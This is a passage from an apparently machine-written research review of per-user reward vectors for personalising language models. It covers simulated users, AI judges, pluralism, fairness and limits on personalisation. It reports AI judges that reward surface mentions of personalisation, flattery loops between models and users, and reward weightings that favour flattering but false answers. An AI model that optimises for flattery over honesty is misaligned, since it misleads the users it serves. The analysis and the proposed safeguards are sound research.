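| Best of ten Gemini answers for this user | 61 |
| Best of ten models' answers, user's tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 60 |
| Best of ten models' answers, user's tastes known exactly | 65 |

Knowing the user matters more here than in *PRISM-X*. The two Gemini rows are the closest to personal best-of-N with one frozen model, and in them knowing the user's tastes adds five points. With ten different models it adds eleven points, because users also differ in which model suits them.

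These are predictions under favourable conditions. The same formula chooses the response and predicts whether the user will like it, so errors in the formula don't count against the router. Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes, and they had to assume that tastes persist. If one person votes for a table on Monday and against one on Tuesday, the data look the same as if two people with opposite tastes had voted. A user vector can use only lasting differences, and the study can't separate these from changes of mood or task.

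### Why prompts helped in one study and hurt in the other

Fradkin and colleagues also turned each simulated user's strongest preferences into at most four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers or tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with these instructions in the prompt won a predicted 68% of comparisons with its usual answers. Choosing the best of ten models' answers won 65% on the same users and prompts. In *PRISM-X*, a description of the user made answers less popular than the generic model's.

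The biggest difference is probably what the prompts contained. The Arena instructions described the exact tastes later used to score the response, whereas in *PRISM-X* the model had to infer from a profile what the person might want. Ratings averaged 52 when the profile contained only demographics and 59 when it also included the GPT-4o summary. The personalised model averaged 65, about 5.8 points above the generic model, which therefore averaged roughly 59. The summaries may therefore have neither helped nor hurt, although Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between types of prompt as minimal.

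Drawing useful instructions from a user's record is hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports a study in which a language model listed facts about users from their real conversations and people then checked them. More than half of the doubtful entries were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Language models also judged 40–60% of the listed facts relevant to a new prompt, while human annotators chose about 20%. A model that reads a profile before every answer is prone to this kind of overuse.

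The models differed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models. Their prompted model also wrote the shortest answers, which lost it votes, whereas the Arena instructions made answers longer or shorter, as each user wanted.

Finally, real people judged one set of answers and a formula judged the other. The formula gives credit for a link whether or not it works, and links accounted for 42% of the gain from instructions. If links had no value, the instructions would win 61% of the time and the best of ten models' answers would win 64% of the time.

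The Arena result also suggests a simple way to use a user vector whose weights apply to features that people can name. A system can fit the vector and then describe it in the prompt, without access to the language model's internals. When the researchers learned each user's tastes from 40 choices and wrote them into the prompt, Gemini kept 63% of the gain it had with the exact tastes.

### Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

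Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It read the person's demographics, a description of their values, and the instructions they had written for an AI system. In one version, it ranked the four conversations the real participant had held. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. Four models form six pairs. If two rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in the opposite order, then

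$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{6}.$$

The score $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 on average for random ones. Without ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. As a benchmark, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings in the same round.

| Comparison with the participant's ranking | Average $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order (%) | Same favourite (%) |
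|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56 | 32 |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The benchmark is demanding because the participants gave both judgements within minutes of each other, and they would probably have agreed with themselves less often after a few days. Even so, the simulated users poorly predicted which model a particular person would like.

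The simulated users did recover the average results, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between the models' overall scores from people and from GPT-4o. But averages can be right even when individual predictions are nearly useless. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A to model B, and a simulator picks A at random 60% of the time, regardless of which person it is simulating. It reproduces the average exactly but agrees with a given person only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. GPT-4o's averages also reversed the comparison that matters most for user vectors, putting the pooled model slightly ahead of the personalised one when it ranked the real conversations.

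GPT-4o was also far more sensitive than real participants to the order of the conversations. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best 7% of the time. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. Random ordering removes this bias from the averages but leaves a lot of noise in each judgement. It would not correct for the effect of length, which was about as strong for GPT-4o as for people.

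The simulated conversations also differed from real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy questions, such as universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. On a scale from 1 to 10, real users scored 1.2 for sycophancy toward the model and simulated users scored 3.4. The model tended to flatter more in its next turn when a real user became more agreeable, but less when a simulated user did. A developer who tested only on simulated conversations could therefore miss a feedback loop in which the user and the model flatter each other more and more.

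GPT-4o with a short profile is a basic simulator, and newer ones are trained to imitate people more closely. The results apply most directly to Li and colleagues' evaluation of P-DPO, where GPT-4o judged in the role of particular PRISM participants, the kind of use that worked poorly here. In PReF's and FaST's main tests, simulated users provided both the answers for fitting and the judgements for testing. Those tests show that a method can learn a consistent taste from a few choices, but not that real people's tastes are as consistent or vary in the same ways.

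### AI judges of personalisation

Language models also judge personalised responses as outside observers, without simulating the user. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues had five models answer prompts with and without facts that human annotators had judged relevant to the user. Three annotators then compared the answers and found 54.6% of the personalised ones no better than the generic ones. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only slightly better answers on average when they personalised, and some open-weight models gave worse ones.

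All the AI judges scored the personalised answers higher than people did. The best judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with human ratings. People also disagreed with one another, so no judge could match them perfectly; the correlation between annotators was only 0.33. But averaging three annotators' ratings removes some of that noise, and a judge that captured their shared opinion exactly would reach a correlation of about 0.77, by the usual formula for averaged ratings.

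The annotators in the study judged answers personalised for someone else. The prompts came from a separate dataset, so the users had never asked those questions. Real users might forgive an awkward personal touch, or find it more intrusive.

One source of error is that some judges reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open-weight models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". People showed almost no preference either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such answers lower scores.

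*APM* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. When the researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, its personalisation score from an AI judge rose by 369%. The same judge also scored a 27-billion-parameter model 16–30% higher on personalisation than a much smaller model, although neither had any information about the user. A general improvement in quality can therefore look like better personalisation.

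AI judges also miss cases where a response should have been personalised but wasn't. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two human annotators each recognised 94.4% of the responses that failed to use relevant personal information, while the best AI judge recognised 63.9%.

Other results look much better for AI judges. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. The nine annotators, all computer science graduate students, read a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful answer. The judge had the same kind of task, so the result shows that it chooses answers much as other outsiders do, but not whether the user would have made the same choice.

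### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* removes some of the ambiguity by specifying what each user wants. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers the points and another that avoids them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash had the best accuracy, 72–76%, which measures how often a generally good answer is also the one this user wanted. General quality helped somewhat, because human raters scored the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. Gemini's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it was given the user's profile and list of points. Judging answers is easy with explicit criteria like these, so the main difficulty is finding out what the user wants.

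Adding a user's past posts and questions directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned this history into a list of the user's likely wishes, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than they had with no information about the user.

PAL scored 49–51% without the user's profile, no better than chance, and 52–57% with it. These scores are weak evidence of how well PAL fits user vectors. The benchmark has one question per user and no earlier choices to fit, so the researchers trained a network to predict PAL's weights from text. The training data came from Chatbot Arena and differ from the benchmark's questions.

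A benchmark score is most useful if it predicts which reward model will lead to better responses. The researchers tested this with six reward models, using each to select the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train a small language model. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier personalised benchmarks, but neither was statistically significant, which would require about 0.89 with only six models. The least accurate of the six models produced the second-best responses in both tests.

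## What per-user vectors do and do not do for pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Suppose someone asks whether their country should legalise cannabis. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a chosen perspective, such as that of a libertarian or a public health official. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would, so if 60% of that population favours legalisation, the model answers in favour 60% of the time.

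### One kind of pluralism out of three

User vectors provide a form of steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues define a steerable model as one that takes a prompt and an attribute and gives a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. A user vector takes the place of the attribute. Sorensen and colleagues list learned user embeddings among the ways to steer a model, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes personalisation as steerable pluralism.

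Anyone familiar with a named attribute, such as utilitarianism, can check whether an answer fits it, but only the user can judge whether a response suits them. A user vector is also limited to what the shared parts of the system can express. If the base rewards measure only length and tone, the vector changes the style of an answer about cannabis but leaves its politics mostly as the shared model's training made them.

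A user vector could favour answers that present several views if a base reward measured balance. But balance would then be another user preference, and a user who disliked it would get one side of the argument. Overton pluralism requires no information about the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives by itself. A developer could use such a model as the shared model and let user vectors adjust only the length and tone of its answers.

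Distributional pluralism is harder to get from user vectors. A service could draw a random person from a representative sample and answer with that person's vector. Over many draws, the answers would reflect what people like to read, which can differ from what they would say. For example, someone with firm views on cannabis may still want an assistant to explain both sides. And in normal use, each person would see only the answers tailored to them.

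Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment makes models less distributionally pluralistic. A frozen model may therefore have stopped producing some perspectives before any user vector is applied, and choosing among its responses can't restore them.

### The case for personal preferences

User vectors don't settle disagreements between users in favor of the majority, as pooled training does, and they don't need demographic labels. Bose and colleagues object to sorting people by demographics or personality because it can overlook differences within each group. Sorensen and colleagues likewise warn that steering a model toward a broadly defined group can stereotype its members.

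A system can still profile people without the labels. When it has little data about someone, it may fill the gaps with data from people who gave similar answers, as CAPE does. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues note in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024) that relying on similar users may count as algorithmic profiling, which places people in categories without their consent.

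Cristina Gârbacea makes the general case for personalisation in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, published in June 2026. Gârbacea starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions together. Gârbacea grants that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but concludes from it that every way of combining conflicting preferences involves a value judgement. The paper's case is that personalisation is a Pareto improvement because it serves people with minority preferences better without making the service worse for anyone else.

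One objection is that pooled models already work well enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare their model with, and that high average satisfaction can hide people the model serves badly. In the *PRISM-X* experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people compared a personalised model with a pooled one, and the personalised model led by only 1.46 points out of 100. This result weakens the first reply more than the second, because a small average gain could still include large gains for a few people.

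### Outputs that many people share

The claim that nobody loses holds only if a response affects only its reader. Gârbacea accepts this limit and argues that behaviour should vary between users only when it mainly affects the user, not when it has external effects such as harm to other people.

Some texts also have many readers. A town can't publish a different flood warning policy for each resident, and a forum needs one set of rules for removing posts. User vectors can predict how each person would rate a draft, but someone still has to decide how to combine the ratings. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system by Michiel Bakker and colleagues that predicts each person's rating of a statement. It then combines the ratings using a rule called a social welfare function to find statements that people with different opinions can agree on.

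The rule for combining users' ratings can change which response is chosen. In the earlier best-of-four example, response A was worth 1 to the first user and 0 to the second, while B was worth 2 and −1.25. If both users must share one response, A has the highest total of the four, although it is neither user's favourite. If three people have the first user's tastes and one has the second's, B has the highest total, 4.75 compared with 3 for A. A rule based on the rating of the worst-off user still picks A. More preference pairs would make the predicted ratings more accurate, but they would not help us decide which rule is fair.

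Adding up rewards also assumes that one person's scores are comparable with another's. But PReF's user vectors tend to grow in magnitude as people answer more questions, so a simple total would give more influence to people who answered more. LoRe's weights always sum to one, which largely avoids this problem but discards some information about how strongly people care.

### Quick choices and considered values

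A preference pair records what someone liked at one moment, perhaps after a few seconds of reading. In their 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues state that they don't assume users would endorse the results of personalisation on reflection, especially when the system infers preferences from behaviour. Their later finding that *PRISM-X* participants rewarded sycophancy illustrates the concern. The logistic loss treats a choice made for accuracy the same as one made because the answer was flattering. Someone who picks several flattering answers gets a positive weight on flattery, even if they would have rejected flattery when asked directly.

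Gârbacea answers another objection, that preferences are too unstable to learn from, by arguing that some are more stable than others. Preferences about communication style tend to last, while the right level of detail may depend on how urgent the question is, so a system should model the two differently. Most methods for fitting user vectors don't make this distinction.

Serving current preferences too well could also discourage people from changing them. Gârbacea calls this value lock-in and argues that autonomy includes the ability to revise one's preferences. The proposed remedy is to learn what people want from personalisation itself, since many would rather avoid a filter bubble, where they mainly see what they already agree with. Comparisons between two answers are unlikely to reveal this wish, because each answer may look fine on its own. Asking users directly and treating what they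 say as a limit on the fitted vector would be simpler.

### Who the shared part leaves out

The base rewards reflect the people whose data trained them. If those rewards don't measure a quality that matters to a new user, more answers from that user can't make up for the omission.

Recruiting people from more countries may not solve this, because *Personalized Alignment Revisited* requires diversity in preferences rather than demographics. But a developer can't know in advance how people's preferences will differ, so recruiting people with different backgrounds is still a sensible way to find out.

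*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on a dataset with eight simulated users, including a minority user who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A reward model trained on all users' pooled data failed to capture the minority user's preferences. Training a separate reward model for each user preserved them, but each model had tens of thousands of labels to learn from, so this approach wouldn't be realistic for most people. A shared reward model with learned user embeddings, based on the method of Li and colleagues, had the best average accuracy of the eight methods but only partly preserved the minority user's preferences.

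Even when the base rewards cover an unusual preference, learning it can take more answers. Suppose the average user has a weight of 1 on formality, with variance 1, and a new user has a weight of −1. With a prior centred on the average user, each answer about a pair that differs by one unit of formality supplies about a quarter as much information as the prior. After $n$ answers, the estimated weight is on average roughly

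$$\frac{1-0.25n}{1+0.25n}.$$

It reaches zero after four answers and is still only −0.5 after twelve, while a typical user gets a good estimate before answering anything. Kirk and colleagues raise the same fairness concern, that marginalised communities may need more personalisation than others and would then have to do more of the work.

A frozen model may also represent some people's preferences poorly. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, ran chosen and rejected responses through language models and compared their average activations. On standard preference datasets, the averages were already distinct in models that had only been pretrained, and alignment moved them up to 40% further apart. On PRISM, which the researchers grouped by participants' location and age, alignment reduced or eliminated the distance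 between the averages.

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that aligned models are poor judges of preferences unlike those they were aligned to. This matters for LoRe because it computes its base rewards from the frozen embeddings of an existing reward model. If the embeddings of two responses don't differ in the quality a user cares about, no weights on those embeddings can recover the difference.

Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The published PRISM plot shows only a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and their systematic statistical tests cover the standard datasets. Averages can also hide information. If half of a group prefers formal answers and the other half casual ones, the chosen and rejected responses have the same average formality, even if the model represents formality perfectly. This wouldn't by itself explain why alignment reduces the distance, but it means a small distance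 doesn't prove the information is gone. A developer could check whether it remains by fitting user vectors separately on embeddings from the pretrained model and from its aligned version.

### Nothing in the formula protects honesty

The usual formula for a personal reward, $w_u^\top R(x,y)$, applies the user's weights to every base reward, including any for factuality or safety, where Li and colleagues thought uniform preferences might be reasonable. If one base reward measures honesty, LoRe can give it a weight of zero, and Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, can give it a negative weight, which rewards dishonesty.

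This can happen even when a user doesn't want dishonest answers. PReF's penalty pulls the weights of untested qualities toward zero, so someone who answered only questions about style could end up with no weight on honesty. In LoRe, learning that a user cares a lot about brevity leaves less weight for everything else.

For example, a blunt, true answer might score 1 on honesty and 0 on flattery, while a flattering, false answer scores −1 on honesty and 2 on flattery. With LoRe weights of 0.3 on honesty and 0.7 on flattery, the true answer gets a weighted total of 0.3 and the false one gets 1.1.

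The frozen model's training gives some protection by making bad responses rare, but searching many responses for the one with the highest reward can undo part of this. If 2% of a model's responses contain an invented source and a user's reward favours those responses, best-of-16 returns one 28% of the time and best-of-64 returns one 73% of the time.

Dong and colleagues measured a similar loss, which they call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning tests and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. On two synthetic datasets, it became much better at predicting those preferences, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, where users disagreed less, the scores hardly changed. These were separately fine-tuned reward models, so the figure can't be applied to a short vector on frozen base rewards. The main tests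 of LoRe and PReF measure how well the methods predict or satisfy users' preferences, not whether the chosen responses are safe or true.

### Kirk and colleagues' bounds on personalisation

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed limiting personalisation with three tiers of rules. Tier One bans content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence, and the model provider must enforce this ban. In Tier Two, the provider or the company running the application can add its own rules. Tier Three contains the user's preferences. A lower tier can't override a higher one, so a user may ask for a rude or sarcastic assistant but not for instructions that the provider has banned.

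The rules can also require certain behavior: for example, a company could insist that its assistant present several viewpoints on contentious topics, however else it adapts to the user. This would add Overton pluralism to a system with user vectors.

The 2024 version divides the same structure into legal bounds, organisational bounds and a remaining zone where users choose freely. One developer might let a model adopt far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Most false statements are legal, so these bounds leave accuracy largely to the companies. Gârbacea is stricter and wants factual accuracy to be the same for everyone, whatever users prefer. Gârbacea places value-laden topics in a middle category, where personalisation is acceptable only with transparency, user control and active safeguards.

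Neither proposal settles who should set the bounds. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues left open which principles should determine what belongs in each tier, except for content that is already illegal. Gârbacea calls for open deliberation and ways to contest the result. The bounds are also hard to enforce on models with public weights, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can build a personalised system without them.

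### Fixing a common part of the reward

One way to build such limits into the reward is to add a term that is the same for everyone:

$$r_u(x,y) = R_0(x,y) + w_u^\top R(x,y), \qquad \lVert w_u\rVert \le B.$$

Here $R_0$ scores honesty and safety, and $B$ limits the length of the user vector. Kirk and colleagues point to the similar idea of combining a learned preference reward with one based on written rules.

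The limit $B$ is necessary because a large enough personal term can outweigh the common one. In the example above, let $R_0$ be three times the honesty score. The true answer then leads by 6 points on the common part. A user with a weight of 5 on flattery and none on honesty would get the false answer, because the personal part favours it by 10 points. With $B=2$, the personal part can favour the false answer by at most $2\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx 5.7$ points, so the true answer wins for every user. A smaller limit gives stronger protection but leaves less room for harmless preferences.

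P-DPO's generic term doesn't do this job, because it doesn't limit what a known user's own embedding can change.

A filter is closer to the tiers. The system first discards every response that fails a safety or accuracy check, then ranks the rest by personal reward, so no user weight can bring a discarded response back. A filter is easy to add to best-of-N without changing the user vector. However, the check can miss bad responses, and a larger pool of candidates is more likely to include one that passes. Soft prompts and steering directions change the text without scoring it, so a developer using them would have to check the finished response and replace it if it fails.

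### An audit of ChatGPT's election answers

In politics, for example, it is hard to separate harmless personalisation from harmful personalisation. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports on a study of 160 US users in five states with competitive Senate races, conducted just before the November midterms. A browser extension sent each question through the participants' own ChatGPT accounts four times, twice with memory off and twice with memory on, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

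The questions covered subjects such as candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither was told which answers were personalised.

With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers also compared how much the ratings differed between pairs of answers, because ChatGPT's answers vary even with the same settings. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

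The judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, while their tone and sources were much the same.

These results are preliminary, and the effect on any single answer is small. They also concern context-based personalisation, in which the model uses information from past conversations instead of a learned user vector. The audit therefore doesn't show that user vectors would produce the same slant.

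The audit does reveal a problem with the proposed bounds. Gârbacea counts emphasis, like style and tone, as something that mainly affects the user and is suitable for personalisation, but in the audit the political slant apparently came from emphasis. A user vector could have a similar effect even without a base reward for politics. If people who like a certain kind of example also tend to support one party, a reward for such examples could favour that party's issues. A developer could test for this by having the model answer the same political questions with many users' vectors and checking whether the slant follows the users' party.

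### Reading and correcting a user vector

Gârbacea notes that a system may be able to infer someone's political views, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences about content and communication style. A user vector may therefore contain private information that the person never gave, and they couldn't tell by reading its numbers.

Kirk and colleagues questioned in 2023 how people could enforce their rights to transparency and erasure when a model is a black box. A user's vector is easy to delete but much harder to understand. Users can read and correct a text profile, but they can't do the same with a soft prompt of 40,960 numbers.

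Short vectors aren't always readable either, because joint training can mix several qualities in one base reward. In the earlier example, weights of 2 on formality and 1 on length became 1.5 on their sum and 0.5 on their difference. Someone who wanted less formal answers might set the first weight to zero. That would reduce their weight on formality from 2 to 0.5, but it would also change their weight on length from 1 to −0.5, so the system would start favouring short answers.

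Gârbacea therefore recommends preference models that people can inspect instead of black-box user embeddings, and wants users to be able to view, correct, override and delete what a system has learned. Some user vectors come close to this. FaST's 20 weights apply to named features such as humour, so a service could show them as sliders. The labels that GPT-4 gave PReF's base rewards are less reliable, because they summarise only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

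With any kind of vector, a service can answer the same prompt with and without it and let the user choose the answer they prefer. That choice can serve as a new preference pair, although one pair may barely change a vector fitted to many earlier answers. An explicit instruction that overrides the vector would take effect immediately.

Even when users can read their profile, the model may not follow it. A user who deletes a sentence about their politics can't be sure that the answers will change, especially if the system can still read the conversations that sentence came from. Comparing answers before and after the edit is a better test than reading the profile.
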